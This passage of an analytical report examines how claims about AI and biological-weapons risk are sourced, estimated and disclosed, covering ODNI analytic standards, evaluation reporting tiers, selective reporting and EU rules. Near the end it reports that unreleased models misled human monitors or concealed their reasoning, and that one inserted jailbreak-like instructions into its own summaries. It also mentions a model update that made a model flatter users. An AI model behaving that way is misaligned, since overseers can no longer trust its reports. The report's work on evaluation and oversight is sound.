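Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson take the opposite view of the trend in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), an opinion piece for TIME. They begin with a demonstration from 2023. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a government building next to the White House. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly. Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about targets and weather. Hersman and Nelson write that this sent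 officials a message about "how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers" to such weapons.

The demonstration was evidence that a chatbot could give detailed advice to an expert. Casagrande already had much of the relevant knowledge, and he presented ingredients rather than a finished virus. "Rapidly" would need a comparison with an earlier date, and "collapsed" would need evidence that people who previously could not make such a weapon now can.

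Later evidence is more mixed. AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant advantage from AI on its core tasks. Hersman and Nelson's next sentence on the subject, that the barriers "have been lowered", is easier to defend. Their main proposal, separate tests covering chemical weapons and explosives, doesn't depend on how fast the barriers to a pandemic are falling.

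### The journey of a classroom exercise

Lentzos and colleagues also trace how a claim about AI and biological weapons reached governments. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked undergraduates to use chatbots to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and given advice about producing them. The journal Science ran a news story, and a series of reports followed. That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Political and technology leaders at his AI summit expressed similar concerns in a declaration, and President Biden ordered an investigation of the risk.

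Anyone citing the exercise as evidence of uplift should ask what the students could have found without a chatbot. Lentzos and colleagues think a person with above-average search skills could already find most or all of this kind of information. A summary based on another summary of the exercise will probably omit this question.

However, their account doesn't prove that Sunak or Biden relied on the classroom exercise. They write only that the reports helped raise awareness, and other evidence was available by then, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. A historian would need the briefing papers to show that the exercise influenced either government.

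Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a supporting report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent reports would raise the probability to 96%. If all three repeat the same original, the probability should rise only to 75%, however many more reports repeat it. Repetition of this kind spread the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware, and the claim's weakness became obvious only when readers went back to the original tables.

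### Reassurance that has gone out of date

In December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Cohere, Mistral AI and other institutions published a review of the evidence on AI and biological risk. They concluded that current language models and biological AI tools did not pose an immediate risk. The evidence included an OpenAI red-teaming exercise and a safety report on Claude 3, both from earlier that year.

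By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. In May Anthropic reported that participants in its bioweapons planning trial did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and it applied stricter safeguards to the model. Someone who cited the review in June 2025 to show that "AI poses no immediate biological risk" would have quoted it accurately, but "current" in the review referred to older models.

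The review could still be right, even about the newer models, despite the developers' new assessments. Anthropic applied its safeguards partly as a precaution, and the laboratory trial that began that summer was inconclusive. But once new models and test results appeared, the review could no longer settle the question.

In September 2024, Lentzos and colleagues cited a July 2023 assessment by British intelligence experts that AI was equivalent to an extremely junior analyst. The assessment was already 14 months old, but they gave its date, which allows readers to discount it. Any negative finding about AI needs a date for the same reason, along with the names of the models tested.

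### The rules in Directives 203 and 206

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, address most of these errors. Intelligence Community Directive 203 covers analysis and Directive 206 covers sources. The agencies adopted common standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates the current versions to January 2015. ODNI has since amended Directive 203, including to require annual training for analysts. An archived ODNI page, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still lists both, with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

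Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, directs analysts to cite the most original source with the information in a usable form. For the MIT exercise, that would be the researchers' own account instead of a politician's speech or the Science story. Analysts must also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its age, access to the facts, motives and possible bias. They must note when the information is much older than the document that contains it, which is the problem with citing a 2023 assessment in 2024. For a complex assessment, the directive strongly encourages a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most, and where they support or contradict each other.

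Analysts must save a record of sources that may change or disappear. The directive's example is a chat transcript, which they must normally keep for at least a year. This rule predates modern chatbots but suits them, since a model may answer differently the next day and its developer may withdraw it. In December 2024, ODNI added a companion standard on citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported.

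Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has nine standards for analysis. One of them gives the words for likelihood a fixed meaning:

| Probability | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
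| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

On this scale, the five judgments at 70% are each "likely", but a conclusion that needs all of them is "very unlikely". "Could" and "may" are not on the scale. Analysts can still use such words to describe a possibility, but readers can't take them as an estimate of its probability.

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% estimate that came from one informant. The directive forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely." A hurried reader could easily take that to mean that an attack is very likely.

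Analysts must also distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. They should state any assumption that supports an argument or fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. For example, an extrapolated doubling time depends on the assumption that past growth will continue. Analysts should name signs that would change their minds.

The directive requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives, especially when they forecast trends or when an unlikely event could do great harm. If recorded incidents rise, for example, one alternative explanation is that detection improved.

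Analysts have to state whether a major judgment is new, unchanged or different from the last one, and explain how new information or different reasoning led to it. AI developers would benefit from adopting this rule.

### What the rules can't do

The directives bind intelligence agencies but not politicians, developers, security firms or opinion writers, so they would not have stopped President Bush from changing the inspectors' "could have" to "likely". ODNI also requires agencies to remove sourcing information from assessments before public release, so outsiders can't check the judgments against their sources.

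It's also unclear how closely analysts follow the rules. One contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that analysts seldom use the probability scale because it is restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Such a debate may be a waste of time when the evidence can't separate 75% from 85%, but it's more useful when the choice is between "likely" and "unlikely". Another piece there warns that analysts can follow the standards' procedure and lose sight of its purpose.

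A written standard also can't settle who should enforce it. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports, saying this would remove bias and restore objectivity. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an essay by a former reviewer of the President's daily intelligence briefing, examines the three reports the agency published. The reviewer finds clear judgments and cited sources in them, and argues that the CIA has not made its case. The CIA and the reviewer appeal to much the same standards, and outsiders can't judge the 16 unpublished reports.

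The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that meticulous analysis may reach a false conclusion and that careless analysis may reach a true one. The sourcing rules still make it easier to find out why an assessment failed, because a reader can check whether the problem lay in a source, an assumption or the reasoning.

### A vague claim rewritten

Here is a typical trend claim:

> AI is rapidly making biological weapons easier to build.

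This illustration shows how an analyst might rewrite it to meet the two directives. The trial and reanalysis cited in the illustration are real, but the likelihoods, the confidence level and the earlier judgment are invented.

> The leading AI models of 2026 are likely to give novices more help with laboratory work on viruses than the models of mid-2025 did. A mass-casualty attack by such novices in the next two years is very unlikely. We have low confidence in both judgments because we know of no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models and have little information about how many people would attempt an attack. Our main source is a randomised trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025, which an industry body helped fund. It found no significant advantage from AI on the core tasks, but it was too small to detect a doubling of success reliably. In November 2026, SecureBio and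 RAND reported that newer models gave more accurate advice, but they did not test whether people could follow it. We assume that better advice leads to more successful experiments. If practical skill is the main obstacle, novices may have gained almost nothing. If a new trial finds no more benefit from 2026 models than from the older ones, we will withdraw our first judgment. In 2025 we judged that AI gave novices little help in the laboratory, and we changed our view because of the November reanalysis.

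The rewritten claim is narrower. It omits "rapidly" because comparing advice at two dates can't show how fast people's success rates are rising. It replaces "biological weapons" with "laboratory work on viruses" because the trial tested skills that are only part of making a weapon. The possibility of an attack is now a separate judgment with its own likelihood.

It's also more than 20 times as long as the original, and many readers will stop after the first paragraph. Directive 203 allows for this by requiring the main message at the beginning. Even if a journalist quotes only the opening sentence, readers will learn which models, users and tasks the claim covers and what it compares them with.

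A full source note would add links to the trial and the reanalysis, and a description of each organisation's interests. Directive 206 would also require a citation for the earlier judgment, so readers could check whether the analyst had described it fairly.

### The objection that proof comes too late

The best objection to strict standards is that the evidence may arrive when it is too late to prepare. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared for a serious harm or unable to prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks.

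Suppose a government needs three years to build better defences against a pandemic, and results from the next good trial of AI assistance are due in one year. If it waits for the results, the defences will be ready in four years instead of three. Waiting would make sense if the defences were very expensive or the trial were likely to show they were unnecessary. Otherwise, the government could begin the slowest work now and decide about the rest after the trial.

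This strongly supports acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't justify describing that evidence as complete. The two directives don't require proof either. Under Directive 203, analysts are to deliver assessments in time for someone to act on them, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Directive 206 allows them to issue an urgent assessment first and add the full sourcing within 30 days.

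Officials can prepare for a "very unlikely" event and call the decision a precaution. A health ministry might write, "We have no evidence that anyone is planning such an attack. We are buying protective equipment now because production takes 18 months." A critic can then dispute the cost or the production time without disproving a threat the ministry never claimed to have found.

An overstated warning can produce useful preparations, and an honest "very unlikely" probably does fail to get money or attention in some cases, as supporters of stronger language may argue. But overstatement can also damage later efforts. Arnold and Mauroni write that after the Iraq war revealed no unconventional weapons, US policymakers put the subject behind them, even as Syria, Russia and other states went on developing and using such weapons.

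The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up. For AI and biological weapons, governments could fund repeated laboratory trials, so that testing each new generation of models doesn't have to wait for researchers to find funding and recruit volunteers. They could also set a date for reviewing each precaution. If a ministry plans to reconsider its purchases after the next trial, it should write down beforehand which results would lead it to buy more and which would lead it to stop.

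## What to publish, what to share privately and what to withhold

A developer that publishes all its test questions, prompts and transcripts makes its assessment easy to check. But it may also give attackers useful instructions, and later models may learn the answers from the internet. These are good reasons to keep some evidence private, but developers can also use them to hide results that are merely embarrassing, so readers need to know how much evidence each reason justifies withholding.

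### Five reasons to withhold details

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information will help someone do harm. That risk justifies withholding the name of a virus, a working laboratory protocol or a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but not the number of questions, the confidence interval or the graders' qualifications, because none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

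The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial, is also concerned about attention hazards. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that a report may make more people aware of how to misuse AI. This reason for withholding information is hard to limit, since any warning about AI and biological weapons draws attention to the subject. But once a developer has announced that its model might help people make such weapons, it can hardly cite attention as a reason to hide how many people took part in its trial.

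The risk that models will be trained on a test (contamination) justifies withholding its questions and answers, but not its topics, its format or the scores of human experts. ISED, Canada's innovation department, points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. This reason no longer applies once everyone stops using the test, though evaluators may still need to withhold questions that are hazardous in themselves.

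Trade secrets can justify withholding harness code or a fine-tuning method, but rarely the token budget or the hours testers spent, which would do little to help a rival copy the work. The decision is harder when the secret is the evidence, as with the proprietary material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its accelerating progress. A company may have sound commercial reasons for such a redaction, but outsiders should still give the claim less weight than if they could see the evidence.

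Security justifies withholding unpatched flaws and details of a developer's defences. It usually justifies only a delay, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed it.

A developer that withholds information can almost always disclose that it did so, what kind of information it withheld and why. Some laws set their own conditions for redactions.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

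The Forum's tiers apply to tests of biological capabilities. The Forum drew them up from discussions with experts, and they reflect preliminary thinking across its member companies.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
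| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, methods of enhancing the model\* |
| Private | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private test data |

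An asterisk means the tier may depend on the result. For example, testers should normally name the model, but not if the name would point attackers to one that is unusually easy to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum would also let testers share a vulnerability more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

If a developer is more likely to withhold details when a test finds a serious problem, the omission can reveal the result. Suppose 20% of tests find a serious vulnerability, and a developer withholds the model's name in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. A reader who sees no name can infer a 67% chance that the test found something serious. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details it will publish regardless of the result.

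Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense, because outsiders may rely on such a claim for their safety, and the evidence for it is less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. Readers then can't tell whether the developer has overstated the danger, which is a problem if governments impose restrictions based on its finding.

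The tiers also conflict with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. STREAM gives full credit only to developers that publish detailed elicitation methods and explain how each test contributed to their conclusions, but the Forum would share most of that material only within trusted networks. The public would learn the score and the risk rating but little of the reasoning that connects them, which is often the weakest part of an assessment. The two may be compatible on threat models, because the Forum would restrict only "fully specified" ones, and a short public account of the attacker and the route to harm could satisfy both.

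The experts disagreed about elicitation in particular. Many wanted developers to publish their methods of enhancing a model, but there wasn't enough consensus to put those methods in the public tier. The Forum suggests developers could publish the number of hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. Hours alone would be a poor guide to quality, but readers could at least see if a test took only one afternoon.

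Researchers sometimes publish more than the Forum advises. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, but the public paper on the laboratory trial it helped fund describes the training, tasks, equipment and statistical analysis. The paper would be much less useful if it gave only the success rates.

### The Canadian division by audience

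ISED bases what to disclose on the audience. The public should get enough detail to understand the results, but nothing that would help with misuse. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can get more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers and system owners may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, because they have to fix them.

ISED and the Forum differ mainly in their defaults. ISED wants evaluators to maximise transparency and make a deliberate decision about each thing they withhold. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. If nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, ISED's approach favours publishing it, while the Forum's favours withholding it.

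ISED also asks for more detail about methods, including the formula or code behind a score and the prompt and version of any AI grader. Its list of what to withhold covers hazardous data, insights from adversarial testing and questions at risk of contamination, but not threat models or detailed methods in general. For jailbreak tests, however, it would withhold any part of the method that could help an attacker, so the two approaches may lead to the same decision.

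Under ISED's guidance, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer, which informs readers about conflicts of interest without helping attackers. Only ISED's guidance covers such conflicts, and the Forum's public tier has no item for them. ISED's guidance is also broader because it covers every kind of AI evaluation, and the Forum's caution would make little sense for a test of translation or arithmetic.

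### Substitutes for full disclosure

When a developer can't publish a question, it can publish a redacted version. Both STREAM and the Forum recommend this, and the Forum gives the example of removing a virus's name. A redacted question still shows whether the model had to recall a fact or plan a procedure. If redaction would leave nothing useful, ISED suggests a synthetic example, which the evaluator writes to resemble the real questions without their hazardous content. The evaluator should then disclose how the example differs in difficulty from the real questions.

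A description of how the evaluator made and checked the data can replace some of the data. A good description would give the number of question writers and their fields, the share of questions that a second expert reviewed, and the number that the reviewers rejected, rather than just state that "experts wrote the questions."

An evaluator can also publish part of a test and withhold the rest. This works best if someone other than the developer keeps the withheld questions. ISED suggests impartial bodies such as the government institutes in its network.

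The strongest substitute is attestation, in which an independent party states that it has seen the withheld details and what it found. A useful attestation specifies what the reviewers saw, what they didn't see and who paid them. Here is an invented one for a private test of 33 questions:

> Two virologists with no financial ties to the developer read all 33 questions and the answer key on 4 May. They judged that 20 questions require planning and 13 require recall. They found one wrong answer, which the developer corrected. They did not see the model's transcripts. The developer could request redactions from this statement but could not change its conclusions.

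Readers of this statement still can't see the questions, and have to trust the virologists instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the virologists are competent and free to disagree in public. Attestation also works better for facts than for contested judgments. Two reviewers can settle whether an answer key exists, but METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic without settling how much of the company's acceleration AI caused.

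### Results that outsiders never see

Even a complete report on one test can mislead if the developer ran other tests and didn't report them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

Publishing only some results can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the developer rules out a capability if the score is below 45%. A single run would fall below that threshold about 16% of the time. If the developer ran the test five times and published only the lowest score, that score would fall below the threshold 58% of the time. A company that sells protection against AI attacks could instead publish the highest of the five.

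Testing several versions of a model also creates an opportunity to report results selectively. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist with questions about whether evaluators tested earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the published results come from a version other than the released one, and how evaluators deal with the risk that some evaluations stay unreported. In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI answers the question about versions in one sentence, saying that results come from the final deployed version unless otherwise stated. The outside evaluator SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one users will get, and another without safety filters or safety training.

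Evaluation Cards, a separate project from EvalCards, is a public website that collects results from many sources and flags missing information. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers gave none of the basic settings for these pairs, while the outside parties gave 17% on average.

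Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than five percentage points. GPT-5's score on a mathematics test, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but a reader with only one source wouldn't know that the scores differed.

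Most of these results come from general benchmarks, so the percentages may not hold for dangerous-capability evaluations. The site's counts also can't include unpublished results. Its checklist has a question about them, but the answer depends on the evaluator's honesty unless there is a record from before the test.

### How a hash can prove that a plan came first

The best such record is a public plan, or preregistration. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks on the site. The site's automatic collection may have missed some plans that evaluators registered.

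A public plan can itself be hazardous if it describes an attack or reveals test questions. Reuel and colleagues' checklist mentions publishing a hash of the plan instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any length. It turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same string.

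A developer could use a hash like this:

1. It writes its plan, including the threshold, and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It publishes the hash in a place where someone else records the date.
3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the plan with the random string, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the earlier one.

If the developer had changed the threshold from 60% to 65% after seeing the score, the two hashes would not match. Without the random string, an outsider who knew the rest of the wording could find the threshold by computing the hash for every value from 0% to 100%. If the plan is too dangerous to publish even after the test, the developer can show it to an independent reviewer, who confirms that it matches the hash.

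The hash proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, and the developer might already have run the test by then. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, shows why the order matters. Its plan is public, and the paper lists where the researchers departed from it, which is good practice. But they describe the plan as predating the paper's release, and that alone doesn't establish that they wrote it before seeing their results.

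A developer could also publish hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds and later reveal the most convenient one. To prevent this, it could number every plan in a public register and promise to account for each by a certain date. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have made real discoveries, sets a stricter rule. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. With a 5% allowance, for example, evaluators could run five audits with a 1% risk of a false positive in each, and abandoning one that was going badly wouldn't allow them to run a sixth.

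### Reports that come late or never

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. In the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. For weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, though some people argue that the promise didn't require Google to publish its report on release day.

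xAI had not made that promise, but it had agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. It launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. A week later there was still no card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Without results, the statement showed only that xAI might know more than the public did.

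xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it the company's first model card. The date on it is that of the last update, so it doesn't establish when the first version appeared. A card should give both dates, along with the model's release date.

A count of model cards won't show how much safety testing companies disclosed, because documents with similar names can have quite different aims. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. In July the company launched Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI says the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities to show where it is most useful.

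OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking at its release, but that card didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the GPT-6 cards, including a 29 October update to the GPT-6 Luna card. An addendum is a reasonable way to document a small change, as long as the developer states which earlier results still apply.

The most complete count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested the others privately. The figures also combine six years and count minor and major releases equally, so they can't show whether disclosure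 is improving. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies.

Length doesn't make up for leaving out any of this information. A better measure of a report is whether readers can find the model version, baseline and uncertainty for a particular test. They need the same facts to check a test in Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 as in STREAM's three-page template.

Reports tied to releases also leave out models that companies use only internally. In November 2026 Axios reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning or misled human monitors during tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Axios cited more than two dozen sources. Readers cannot find out how often the behaviour occurred or whether the testers were trying to provoke it. A company can document a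 model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2 in its August risk report.

OpenAI has set deadlines for disclosing unexpected model behaviour. In September it reported six incidents, including one in which an unreleased model had inserted jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of its own summaries. The earliest of the six dated back to October. The company will now publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer. Each report should give the date staff first noticed the problem, so that outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets these deadlines.

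### Reporting safeguards for each way of using a model

When a developer relies on safeguards to justify releasing a capable model, readers need evidence about the safeguards as well as the capability. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. One is that developers should report on each major deployment setting instead of once per model, because the same model may have different protections in different places. This table uses invented figures:

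| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless biology questions blocked | Expert time needed to find a general bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 99% | 3% | More than 200 hours |
| Programming interface | 96% | 2% | 40 hours |
| Vetted laboratories | 50% | 0.2% | Not tested |

If the three settings received 90%, 9% and 1% of harmful requests, the overall block rate would be 98%. Reporting only that figure would be accurate but hide the weaker settings, and a determined attacker will look for the weakest one. The low block rate for vetted laboratories may be justified, since their researchers need answers that others shouldn't get. GovAI supports giving vetted researchers such access, with extra oversight to compensate for the relaxed restrictions.

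The third column matters because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million biology questions in the chat app are harmful, the app's filter stops 99 of them and blocks almost 30,000 harmless ones. A developer that reported only the 99% figure could raise it by blocking nearly every question. GovAI therefore wants developers to report these false positives and use shared benchmarks so that readers can compare companies. It also asks how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they do.

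Safeguards adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable model in the same danger category. GovAI recommends that developers specify in advance how their requirements will rise, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Its proposals are preliminary, and existing tests mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

AI companies have varied widely in how much they disclose. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post that compares four of them, credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their biological safeguards are robust. It says that Google DeepMind's report contains almost no information about safeguards and that xAI doesn't explain what it means by "filters".

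xAI did set a threshold for misuse, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. But it didn't say whether Grok 4 met the threshold, according to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The threshold is also weak against persistent users. If a model answers 5% of such queries at random, someone who tries 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

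### Openness by default or restricted sharing

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders find mistakes that developers miss. Transformer cites a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, a problem that OpenAI's own tests failed to catch. It also quotes an analyst who studied OpenAI's published biological tests of o1-preview and couldn't tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. The analyst could make that criticism only because OpenAI had published the tests. Openness also gives governments and health services time to prepare for a new capability. Transformer argues that without binding regulation, openness is the only workable check on the companies.

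The case for restricted sharing is strongest when defenders can act on information before attackers get it. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to selected organisations that would use it for defence. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that this gave defenders time to find and fix exposed systems. Publishing the vulnerabilities at once would have helped attackers too. Biology may call for a longer delay than software, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a patch.

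Restriction has had mixed results, however. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because similar models had become available by then. OpenAI couldn't have known the outcome, so its caution wasn't necessarily wrong, but the case shows that withholding work gives little extra time when others can soon reproduce it.

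Most of what a reader needs to judge a test isn't dangerous, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview but published its system card. ISED's default therefore seems better, with the Forum's caution reserved for the few items that would directly help an attacker, such as exploits, protocols and working jailbreaks.

Deciding who should receive those items is harder. SecureBio calls the early access to Mythos an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials who worried about its safeguards had to raise their concerns informally. A company that picks its own recipients can also leave out its critics. Before the next such model arrives, governments and developers could agree on a list of recipients that includes at least one reviewer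 the developer didn't choose.

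## What laws and agreements require developers to document

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to document severe risks, and many of the same companies have also made voluntary promises. The laws differ in whether the documents must include the baseline, error range and test conditions that a reader needs to check a score.

### A detailed European report, mostly for officials

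The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, metrics and method for finding limitations, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

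The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. It considers the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did that July, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

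The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explain how the provider ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. It must compare the scores with human baselines (where these apply), other versions of the model, and results under other settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better evidence than cherry-picked examples like those in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card.

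Appendix 3 of the chapter sets three scientific standards for the tests. Internal validity means a result is true of the test and doesn't come from a flaw in the method, such as leaked questions. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else using the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, which draws on the Code, lists these standards alongside state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins.

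To show that a test is reproducible, a provider almost has to record the model version, the prompts and the token budget. The required contents of the Model Report don't list a confidence interval separately, but it would be difficult to show internal validity without one.

Appendix 3 also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or if it could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

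The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The provider normally has to deliver it by the time the model goes on the market, but can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

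The European Commission notes in the Code's transparency chapter that Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers the Act's extra documentation duties for models with systemic risk. Under that measure, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has therefore been able to demand documents about new models, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

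Reed and colleagues graded three 2025 reports against STREAM. The models in those reports count as existing models, so the Commission can't enforce these duties for them until August 2027.

### California's summaries

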